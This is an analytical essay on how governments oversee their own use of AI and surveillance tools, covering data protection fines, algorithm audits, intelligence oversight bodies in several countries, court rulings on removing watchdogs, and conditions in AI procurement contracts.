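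The Austrian police have used the technology since 2020, and the same objection applies to every search that relied on the same power. But the complaint concerned one man, and epicenter.works was still demanding an end to the practice when it announced its victory. The Austrian police were the only one of the three forces still using the technology when their regulator ruled, and they did not stop straight away. They may not have to stop at all if Austria's parliament passes a more specific law.

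Regulators can also act against the vendor directly, as in Canada, but this can take years. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed and won at the first tribunal, then largely lost at the second, which gave it permission to appeal again (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The dispute was ongoing in October 2026, when Clearview argued that an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

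### Audits of government algorithms

Data protection authorities are mainly concerned with personal data, while an auditor can examine whether a system works, who is responsible for it and who can access it. When the Netherlands Court of Audit set out to examine government algorithms in 2021, it found that the government had no list of basic requirements for them, so the court drew one up in consultation with the agencies. It then tested nine algorithms at nine agencies. The court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three met all the requirements.

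The police had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its software judged passport photos correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine agencies did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The algorithm that awarded housing benefits was one of the failures, because its IT controls were weak. It belonged to the department behind the childcare scandal, which had received its fine six months earlier.

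The Netherlands Court of Audit chose the nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) through a risk analysis, not at random, so the failures don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were defective. One of the three that passed helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive, which shows that even an algorithm with serious consequences for people could meet the standard.

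The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The junior minister for digitisation promised to fix the shortcomings. The auditors called the response from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because it seemed to contradict her plans, but they could only ask the responsible minister to step in. An audit that depends on cooperation may therefore be weakest where it matters most, since these two agencies have more coercive power than most of the others in the sample.

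Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems and had listed only 5% in the public register. This is partly understandable, since 167 of the systems were still experiments. But the auditors also saw an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. The AI Act's exemption for providers who judge their own products has the same weakness.

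Inspectors can still find serious errors. In February 2026, Dutch justice ministry inspectors criticised the algorithms that the probation service used to estimate whether people would reoffend (DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026)).

### Dismissing the inspectors

American inspectors general have a good deal of access but little job security. The president can remove them but must by law give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Donald Trump dismissed the inspectors general of 18 agencies. According to *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025), the only inspectors general of cabinet-level agencies who kept their jobs were those at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

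The dismissals came in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Eight of the inspectors sued, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* covers the case. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could notify Congress and remove them again 30 days later, so they had not shown the irreparable harm that such an order requires. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the next stage of the case, but they are now arguing about remedies such as back pay.

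The judge's reasoning is hard to fault, and it shows how little the law protects inspectors general. The law requires a president to wait a month and give reasons before removing one, but a president who ignores this may owe only some back pay.

*Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a 2026 commentary from Executive Functions, reports that about 20 inspectors general had lost their jobs. The Senate had confirmed eight replacements, most with ties to the administration, and the White House had restricted hiring and funding for inspectors' offices. One dismissal followed a critical report about the foreign aid agency USAID, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. At the Defense Department, the new inspector general froze a staff proposal to evaluate the targeting of suspected drug boats, partly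 because he feared the review could become political.

But some inspectors have remained active. Joseph Cuffari, who kept his post as inspector general at Homeland Security, investigated an advertising campaign by the department's secretary, Kristi Noem, and told Congress in March 2026 that she and her team had "systematically obstructed" his office. The new inspector general at the Labor Department investigated that department's secretary over alleged travel fraud. A 2022 law also limits whom the president can choose as an acting inspector general, so career officials fill many of the vacancies.

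These investigations were mostly about misconduct and wasted money, which a White House may want to expose. An investigation of Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that immigration agents use, would be a harder test of Cuffari's independence because it could hinder a policy the president supports.

Some American regulators used to have stronger protection. From 1935, a Supreme Court precedent called *Humphrey's Executor* let Congress create agencies whose leaders the president could remove only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, without giving any of the reasons the law required. The majority held that the president must be free to remove anyone who exercises executive power on his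 behalf, because otherwise voters cannot hold him responsible for what the executive branch does.

One of the fired commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, replied that presidents can now "fire watchdogs who won't put politics over principle, and replace them with lapdogs", as FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* reports. The majority's argument works fairly well for an agency that regulates companies, since voters can punish a president for regulating badly. It is much weaker for a watchdog that examines the president's own administration, because voters may never learn what a dismissed official would have found.

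The ruling mostly limits what Congress can create. It did not remove an existing check on government AI, because the FTC mainly regulates companies. An American version of a European data protection authority that could order federal agencies to stop using a system would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its head at will. The court left open whether Congress can protect officials who have no executive power from dismissal. A body that only investigates and reports might qualify, but it would have to rely on publicity. The ruling doesn't settle the position of inspectors general or of the US privacy board that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

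EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, and in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken it by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. The Dutch authority was protected against such early removal when it investigated the tax office, but the investigation still took more than three years, so secure tenure alone doesn't make an inspectorate effective.

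### Fines paid with public money

The Dutch fines are open to the common objection that the public pays them. Andre Walter, a data protection lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that the €2.75 million fine would flow back into the general budget, which also funds the tax office. The data protection authority thought the violations had probably affected hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly more than a million. If a million people were affected, the fine came to €2.75 per person, none of which went to them. Even the legal maximum of €20 million would have come to €20 per person.

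The publicity a fine attracts is a stronger argument for it when the regulator uncovers the problem itself. When the Dutch authority fined the tax office, the government had already resigned, so the publicity came too late to deter it. The blacklist and the Swedish police's use of Clearview were also in the news before regulators acted. The Dutch authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, admitted that the fine could not undo the harm but called it "an important step in a wider recovery process" (DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021)). An official finding of discrimination probably did matter to the victims.

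Orders to stop processing data or delete it are a stronger remedy, because they take away something the agency wants and the finance ministry can't make up the loss from another budget. They also help people who haven't complained, because an order can cover everyone in a database. Their main weakness is that they can come too late. An order made in July 2017 would have removed nationality from the Dutch risk model 15 months earlier, but the authority did not yet know that the model used it.

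Officials could also be personally liable. The Dutch authority addressed its decision to Wopke Hoekstra, the finance minister, but fined his office rather than him. Making officials pay whenever their software breaks the law would probably go too far, since they might avoid useful systems or stop recording problems. A penalty for misleading a regulator would be narrower and would target the behaviour that delayed the Dutch investigation. It would still be hard to apply, because it would require proof that the official knew the answer was wrong. The Dutch authority found only that the statements of July 2017 were incorrect and had obstructed its work.

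## Oversight of AI in intelligence agencies

The Dutch tax office misled its regulator for up to 21 months, but the parents it pursued knew they had lost money. Most people watched by an intelligence service never find out, so oversight falls mainly to a few judges, inspectors and reviewers with access to secret files. Lawmakers mostly designed these bodies to control what agencies collect, but AI matters most after collection, when software selects which messages an analyst will read.

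### Why surveillance targets can rarely sue

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The law lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, from American technology companies without individual warrants. The claimants regularly spoke to people the government was likely to target.

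The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the claimants had no standing, because future harm must be "certainly impending". For them to suffer harm, the government would have to target one of their contacts, use Section 702 instead of another power, get a court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contact's communications, and catch a conversation that included one of the claimants. They couldn't prove this would happen because the list of targets is secret. Some had flown abroad to talk in person, but the majority held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they only fear.

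The majority denied that this put the programme beyond challenge, partly because prosecutors would have to notify any defendant against whom they used the evidence. But the Justice Department did not start giving defendants this notice until October 2013, months after Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked details of the surveillance.

Claimants who establish standing can still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. In 2017 an appeals court found that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had plausibly alleged that the NSA was copying some of its internet traffic. In 2021 the same court dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it. In the Dutch SyRI case, by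 contrast, the government lost because it would not reveal its risk model to the court.

AI makes it even harder to sue, since a claimant would also have to show what the software did with their data. Even basic facts about its use are scarce. Common Dreams quotes two campaigners who sued the NSA for records on its AI. They said "that's about all we know" after listing a few uses, such as language processing and monitoring the agency's own analysts.

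### Britain's double lock

A British agency that wants to intercept communications in bulk, or to keep a large dataset about mostly innocent people, usually goes through these steps under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016:

1. The agency applies to a minister for a warrant and explains why it is necessary and proportionate.
2. If the minister agrees, a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, reviews the decision. Except in urgent cases, the warrant takes effect only if the commissioner approves it.
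3. Inspectors who work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner later check how the agency used it.
4. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

The tribunal largely avoids the problem in *Clapper* because complainants only have to show that their situation puts them at some risk of being spied on, not that an agency actually did it. The tribunal can read secret files and order the agency to destroy data or pay compensation. The European Court of Human Rights praised it as a remedy in *Big Brother Watch v. UK* (2021), although it found Britain's earlier bulk interception rules unlawful. But a complainant who loses usually learns only that the tribunal did not rule in their favour, which could mean that the surveillance was lawful or that there was none.

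A 2023 ruling shows that the tribunal can examine an agency's internal conduct but is cautious about ordering remedies. It found that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years held data unlawfully on a system without proper controls on copying and deletion, and that the Home Office had approved warrants without making adequate enquiries. But it refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data, partly because of the risk to national security. The double lock had not prevented the problem because the commissioners had relied on MI5's assurances about how it handled data.

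Parliament relaxed the double lock in 2024 for bulk datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, such as news archives. A judicial commissioner approves a category of datasets, and for the next year the agency can authorise each dataset in that category itself. The agencies had told Lord Anderson, a senior barrister who reviewed the law in 2023, that the full procedure was too slow for material that anyone else could use, including to train machine learning models. This is a reasonable complaint, because a start-up can train a model on public text without a minister's approval.

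The new test's weakness is that its listed factors concern the data, such as whether people made it public themselves, and not how the agency will use it. A photo someone posts online may carry little expectation of privacy, but Clearview built its face search engine from billions of such photos. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court handled this better by requiring stronger justification for broader analysis.

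### Dutch inspections of automated analysis

In the Netherlands, an intelligence service needs a minister's permission to use an intrusive power, and a board called the TIB checks that permission before the service can act on it. The TIB's decision is binding. A second body, the CTIVD, supervises the civilian service (AIVD) and the military one (MIVD) during and after their operations. Until 2024, the CTIVD could mostly only recommend changes, except when it ruled on complaints.

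In July 2024, a temporary act moved some of the checks from the TIB to the CTIVD, mainly for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. The act responded to the services' argument that they couldn't describe an operation in enough detail in advance when hackers kept switching servers. The CTIVD can now order the services to stop certain activities, including hacking and automated data analysis. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan.

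The shift from advance approval toward supervision during use may be an improvement for AI. A board that approves a model in advance can judge only what the intelligence service promises, and many errors appear only once analysts use the model. But supervision protects people only if the supervisor finds the problem, and the CTIVD cannot watch every system.

Dutch law also sets specific rules that the CTIVD can check. The services must look after the quality of their algorithms and models, and they may not act against a person solely on the result of automated analysis. CTIVD (2021) examined how the services chose tools that automatically search open and commercially available sources, whether the data was reliable, and whether the use met the rules on automated analysis. It concluded that the law's general power to consult open sources offered too few safeguards for tools this intrusive.

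In 2026 the CTIVD inspected the Dutch secret services' bulk datasets, which consist mostly of data about people who are not targets and never will be. It warned that AI could make such data both more useful and more intrusive. According to *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026), a summary by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD found that too many employees had access to too much data, and that the services kept data too long and used some of it for purposes the rules did not allow. The CTIVD, which had found such faults before, made thirteen recommendations.

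The ministers traced many of the findings to technical management. In their reply, which the Dutch senate published (Eerste Kamer, 2026), they promised more logging and described software that will limit an employee's access to the period their permission covers. The software should help because access will end automatically, without anyone having to remember to remove it.

An earlier CTIVD report, *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, found that the services could search intercepted data for investigations other than the one that had justified the interception. The law permits this, but the inspectors doubted whether parliament had foreseen it. AI will make this reuse more tempting because it makes searching old data for a new purpose easy.

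### Canada's review agency

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can pursue a single review across every federal department involved in national security. It has a right to almost all the information they hold, apart from Cabinet secrets. NSIRA can only make recommendations, but a separate Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves some activities and datasets in advance.

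In October 2025, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told ministers that it was starting a study of AI across the security agencies (NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025)). The study covers how the agencies define, use and oversee AI, according to CJME, a Canadian news outlet. The definition matters because agencies can avoid rules on AI by calling a tool something else. According to a notification letter from its chair, Marie Deschamps, NSIRA may ask for access to systems and inspect some of them independently, which would teach it more than reading descriptions of them.

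Some intelligence uses of AI are routine. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) describes the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's plan to test AI for transcribing and translating recordings. Such tools could still do harm, because a mistranslated joke can look like a threat and an analyst who doesn't speak the language won't notice the error.

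NSIRA sends its classified reports to ministers and publishes annual summaries that include its findings and the agencies' responses. If a minister rejects a recommendation, NSIRA can't force the agency to comply, but Parliament and the public can usually see the refusal.

### The American surveillance court and automated tools

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules by which agencies choose targets, store data and search it under Section 702 once a year, but it does not approve each target. Goitein (2026), a surveillance law specialist at the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, told the Senate that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases. Outside experts must now take part in the annual review, but she objects that Congress has limited the issues they may address. The court does sometimes refuse, as in January 2025, when it rejected a surveillance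 technique under another part of the law, according to a notice by the director of national intelligence (ODNI, 2025).

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, explains two of the court's decisions on automated analysis. An NSA analyst who wants to search the raw data must have a foreign intelligence purpose and record a justification. In 2023 the NSA exempted "processing" from these rules and defined it to include "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" data. The exemption applies only if the software neither shows the information to a person nor uses it in an investigation. The court accepted this, reasoning that the harm to privacy comes when someone inspects the data or acts on it. The next year it approved a CIA tool that mines data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst includes it in a search.

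The government has redacted most of the technical details, so the note infers that the tools probably resemble a search engine with a large language model, indexing messages by meaning as well as exact words. It supports the court's approach and proposes a "human observability" test, under which stricter rules would apply once a system makes private information visible to a person.

This test protects people from having their messages read without justification, but it does little about errors. If software wrongly labels a student's messages as suspicious, the harm begins then, even though nobody sees the messages until an analyst runs a lawful search. The label may be why the analyst reads that student's messages and not somebody else's.

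The FBI has already had trouble with the boundary between processing data and searching it. In August 2024 Justice Department overseers discovered a "filtering" tool that let agents search Section 702 data for Americans' communications. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI did not count these searches, record the reasons for them or get the approvals that Congress had required in April 2024. The department reported that it had switched the tool off in early 2025.

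The surveillance court addressed the subject again in a classified ruling on 17 March 2026. The Brennan Center, drawing on newspaper reports, says the FBI had been using another such tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites a New York Times report that the court barred the agencies from using such filters to examine particular people's communications. Neither organization says the tools used AI, but an AI assistant that narrows search results would raise the same question of whether each step is a new search.

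The government had to publish the court's March ruling within 180 days, by 13 September. Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that EPIC requested the ruling in October, was granted fast-track treatment, heard nothing more and sued on 24 November. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Section 702 had expired in June and its supporters were trying to renew it through a defence bill. Although the law has expired, the ruling allows the surveillance to continue until March 2027. Congress may therefore vote on the law before the public can read what the court found wrong with it.

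### The privacy board with one member

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to review counterterrorism programmes. It can read classified files and publish what it finds, but it can't order an agency to change. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

In January 2025 the White House asked the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign and dismissed them when they did not, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May Judge Reggie Walton ruled the removals unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them. He wrote that members "beholden to the very authority" they oversee could not do their job (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).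 The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order that summer, then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*. That decision, in June 2026, let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. The board members' case was still undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with them.

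*Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect members of a board that only investigates and advises from dismissal, but the government may not need to win on that question. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) points out that the statute sets six-year terms but doesn't expressly bar the president from dismissing members early. Walton inferred the protection from the board's purpose, and the appeals judges could disagree with him. Congress could settle this part of the dispute by writing the protection into the law, though the courts would then have to decide whether it was constitutional.

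Without a quorum, the board can't open new investigations or issue its own reports, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Its staff can still publish under a policy the full board adopted in 2024. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report, judged that recent reforms were working. It reported that FBI searches for Americans fell by 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and that 98.5% of those in the months after the reform followed the rules. The Brennan Center replies that these totals leave out searches made with the filtering tools. If so, the audits left out those searches too.

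The staff also worried in their report that agents afraid of making a mistake might not run useful searches. That is a fair concern, since information from Section 702 appeared in 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. But critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed the report as the work of one member who supports the administration. This is a little unfair to the staff, who began the project with the full board's approval and later criticised the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats. The board's list of its recent work, *Events and Press*, includes a forum on banks that close customers' accounts, but nothing on AI.

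### Access to models, training data and use

| Overseer | Collection and training data | The model and its use | Can it order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British commissioners | Approve most bulk datasets one by one, and less private ones by category | Can inspect systems, but the law requires no separate approval for a model | Yes, by refusing a warrant; the tribunal can also make orders |
| Dutch TIB and CTIVD | TIB approves intrusive collection; CTIVD inspects what the services keep | CTIVD checks algorithms against a legal duty of quality | TIB yes; CTIVD for some activities |
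| Canada's NSIRA | Can see nearly all files | Can ask to inspect systems; is studying AI | No |
| US surveillance court | Approves yearly rules for Section 702 data | Rules on automated tools that the government describes to it | Yes |
| US privacy board | Can read classified files on counterterrorism | Could examine a tool as part of a review, but can't open one now | No |

All five oversight bodies can, to some extent, review more than how intelligence is collected, but the Dutch supervisor has the clearest legal standard for judging a model. Access to a model's files wouldn't be enough in any of these countries, because the files show little about how often the model is wrong. An inspector would also need to run the model on cases with known answers, compare its errors across languages or nationalities, and see what analysts did with its results.

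Suppose an agency lawfully collects a million messages, of which 100 concern a real plot. A model finds 99 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless messages. Around 99% of the flagged messages are then false alarms, even though the model seems very accurate. An overseer who checked only whether the collection was lawful would find nothing wrong. Whether the false alarms do serious harm depends on how the agency handles them, for instance whether an analyst discards them or adds the senders to a watchlist.

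American agencies report more than 99.8% compliance with the rules on choosing surveillance targets under Section 702. That is a good record, but it covers only the choice of targets and does not measure what the agencies' software did with everyone else's messages.

### Data that agencies buy

An agency can also buy data that it would otherwise need a warrant to demand. The US Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency has taken the view that the ruling doesn't apply when it buys location data from a broker, and the NSA has confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet use. Agencies argue that they should be free to buy what any company can, but unlike a marketing firm, an agency can put people on a watchlist, and with AI it can extract much more from the data,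 such as who regularly meets whom.

The surveillance court does not routinely review these purchases. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for many of them, but it did not become law. Goitein warned the Senate that if Congress restricts surveillance under only one law, the government can turn to a more permissive one.

British law is stricter because its rules on bulk personal datasets apply whenever an agency keeps or examines the data, however the agency got it. A purchased dataset therefore needs a warrant or, if it is not very private, a lighter authorisation. The 2024 act also requires a warrant to examine a dataset held on another organisation's computers, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by leaving the data there.

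### Deeks and the double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, argues that using AI for national security puts one black box inside another. The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, and the inner box is the AI, whose reasoning even its developers may be unable to explain. Overseers with security clearance can get past the secrecy, but they may find that the officials using the AI don't fully understand it either.

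The cases above support the first half of her argument better than the second. The faults that overseers found in MI5's storage, the Dutch datasets and the FBI's filters concerned access, deletion and record-keeping, which any competent inspector can understand. Inscrutable models do not seem to have caused any of them. But this evidence is skewed because overseers find the problems they know how to look for, and a subtly biased model could pass every inspection of its access logs.

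Deeks's best-known proposal is to regulate high-risk national security AI like covert action. A US president who wants to secretly influence events abroad must approve the operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees of Congress. A similar rule for AI would make one person responsible and give legislators facts they can't easily discover. It would suit a few grave decisions, such as letting software select targets for attack, but not the hundreds of ordinary tools that sort, translate and rank messages, since no president could usefully review them all. Someone would also have to decide which systems count as high-risk, and US civilian agencies already tend to reclassify their systems when a label brings extra duties.

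She also places a lot of trust in lawyers and policy officials inside the executive branch, who see a system early and can ask for changes before anyone uses it. The FBI's record partly supports this. Justice Department overseers caught the first filtering tool, which an outsider would have struggled to find. But if the reports about the second are right, the same department approved it and only a court objected. Internal lawyers are a useful first check, but an outside body needs to be able to overrule them.

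She also recommends better technical staff for Congress and the courts, which would help to open the inner box, though experts can test only the tools they know about. A simpler rule would have helped with the FBI's tools. It would treat any use of software to bring up a named person's communications as a search, whatever the agency calls it, and require the software to log who ran it and why. Overseers could enforce that rule without understanding how the model works.

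## Conditions in government purchasing contracts

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, and an agency can use the purchase contract to require tests, documents and limits on data without a new law or a lawsuit. For example, it can require the software to log every search. But an agency that builds its own software has no such contract, and one that buys software often sets the conditions on its own use.

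### From tender to renewal

Suppose a city wants software that transcribes emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. It can set conditions at four points.

1. At the tender, the city publishes its requirements and companies compete to meet them. This is the best time to ask for something awkward, because a company that refuses may lose to a rival.
2. The contract turns the winner's promises into duties.
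3. At acceptance, the city tests the system and can refuse to pay if it fails.
4. At renewal, the city can renegotiate or leave.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that purchases lock in decisions about oversight for years, and that some contracts run for a decade or more.

The acceptance test can catch only the problems that the contract's standard covers. Say the city tries the software on 10,000 old calls, 9,000 from native speakers and 1,000 from people with strong foreign accents. The software misjudges 4% of the first group (360 calls) and 14% of the second (140 calls), for a total of 500 errors, or 5% overall. The software passes if the contract requires only 95% overall accuracy, but fails if the contract also caps errors at 6% for each group. In that case, the vendor has to fix it before the city pays.

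| Term | What it gives the buyer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audit access | A right to inspect the system or send in an independent expert | The vendor withholds its code as a trade secret |
| Documentation | A record of training data, intended use and known weaknesses | The vendor writes it like an advertisement |
| Limits on data reuse | A ban on using public records to train the vendor's other products | The buyer can't see what the vendor does with its copies |
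| Performance by group | A maximum error rate for each group of people | The buyer has too few test cases from small groups |
| Right to end the contract | A way out if the system fails or the buyer changes its mind | Staff depend on the product and have no replacement |

### Templates in Europe and the United States

Few towns employ a lawyer who can draft such terms, so larger bodies have written templates. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible and cooperate with audits. The supplier must also help the public body explain to people how the system reached a result about them.

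Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the current version of the clauses, published in March 2025, as non-binding, so no one has to use them. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) includes a disclaimer that the text "does not reflect an official position of the European Commission".

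Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses contain no substantive limits on AI development or use. They also leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. He is right that a duty to be accurate means little until somebody sets the required level, and the buyers who most need a template are the least able to set it. But he may undervalue how early the clauses can take effect. The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems start only in December 2027, while a contract binds the supplier as soon as both sides sign it. A benefits office could therefore get documentation and logs well before the Act requires them.

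The American templates came from city officials. When staff in San José, California, asked companies about privacy and data use, the companies hesitated to answer, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The city found that other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition. It had more than 150 members when it published its templates in March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which singles out the standard contract clauses and the vendor questionnaire. Companies can ignore one city's questions more easily than the same questions from 150 agencies.

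The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a questionnaire for vendors, asks "How was the AI system trained? What data was used?" It also asks vendors to describe every configurable feature and its default setting. These defaults matter because they may determine whether outside agencies can search a city's data. FAS wants states to require vendors to complete fact sheets like this to win and renew contracts, which would give them a reason to fill them in properly.

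In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how people produce, interpret and use the FactSheet, and noted how little evidence there was on such documents. But neither their study nor, it seems, any other has measured whether purchasing conditions changed what an agency then did with its AI. Such a study would have to compare similar agencies with and without the conditions, for instance on how often police officers searched a database without recording a valid reason.

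### The White House memorandum on buying AI

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, sets binding rules for how US federal agencies buy AI. It came out on the same day as M-25-21, the memorandum on using AI. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists requirements for each stage from market research to the end of the contract, including performance monitoring and protection against "lock-in", where a buyer becomes too dependent on one supplier to switch.

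Under M-25-22, a vendor needs an agency's explicit consent before it trains commercial AI on the agency's non-public data. If the agency expects to use the product for high-impact purposes, the contract must let the agency carry out the testing and monitoring that M-25-21 requires. The rules apply to tenders issued since autumn 2025 and to older contracts when an agency extends them.

Under M-25-22, an agency can therefore no longer use a contract it wrote as an excuse for failing to test a system. But like its companion memo, M-25-22 does not cover national security systems and gives the public no right to enforce it.

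### Who can enforce the terms

Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If a vendor breaks its promise to test an AI system for bias, the people whom the system treats unfairly generally can't hold the vendor to that promise. The agency can, but it may be reluctant to because it would have to admit that it bought a bad product. The vendor would also prefer that its other customers not hear about the failure.

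Teachers in Houston were not parties to the contract under which their school district paid SAS, a software company, to calculate a "value-added" score for each of them. The method estimates how much a teacher's pupils should have improved in tests, compares that with how much they did improve, and attributes the difference to the teacher. The district used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them.

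The teachers' union sued. Its expert gave unrebutted testimony that a teacher could not verify a score without the secret material. Even the district had difficulty correcting a mistake, because changing one teacher's data required rerunning the whole calculation, which could alter everyone else's score.

In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, rejected most of the union's claims but allowed a trial on whether the district had denied teachers due process by giving them no meaningful way to challenge their scores. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body makes such decisions with secret algorithms, the proper remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled that October. It agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them, and it paid US$237,000 towards the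 union's legal fees.

The ruling protects both sides' legitimate interests fairly well. A company can keep its secrets, but a government that wants to dismiss people based on a score has to buy a score that those people can check. The district could have avoided the problem by requiring bidders, in the tender, to let an independent expert recalculate a sample of scores in confidence. It had little reason to ask for this, since its own officials' jobs were not at risk.

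Most purchasing conditions bind the vendor but only give the agency information, which it is free to ignore. An agency that is eager to use a doubtful system is also unlikely to write conditions that restrict it. Publishing contracts and test results would help, as would a clause that lets affected people enforce certain terms. Another solution is to give the decision to someone other than the agency using the system, as many American cities do with police technology.

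### Councils and surveillance technology

About two dozen American cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances, starting with Santa Clara County, California, in 2016. Under a typical ordinance, the police must publish a report on what a tool does and a policy for its use, the public can comment, and the elected council votes before the police buy or use it. The police then report on its use every year.

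These laws give the decision to elected officials, but councils often approve what the police ask for and can have trouble telling what they are approving. In March 2026, Berkeley's Police Accountability Board (2026) reviewed plans to put the police department's licence-plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on a single platform run by Flock Safety. The board received the company's master contract on the afternoon of 10 March and had reviewed it only briefly when it wrote its recommendations. Voters can also loosen an ordinance, as San Francisco's did in 2024 when they allowed the police to use new surveillance technology for up to a year before bringing a policy to the city's elected board.

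Flock's license plate readers have become the biggest test of local control. The cameras photograph passing cars, and Flock's software reads the plates and stores the results in a database that police can search. Departments can share their data, so a city that buys cameras to find stolen cars may also be helping agencies it has never dealt with. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) links the backlash to President Trump's immigration crackdown. StopFlock's *Why some cities are canceling Flock license plate reader contracts*, a campaign group's summary of NPR reporting, cites revelations that the Border Patrol and other federal agencies had accessed local data without consent.

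Petrovich (2026), in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*, reports that Pflugerville, Texas, was a party to the camera contract but learned how its data was being used from a resident. Sam Aly filed a public records request, which revealed that hundreds of outside police agencies had been searching the data for months. The city manager told staff to cover the lenses, and the council then voted unanimously in August 2026 to end the contract.

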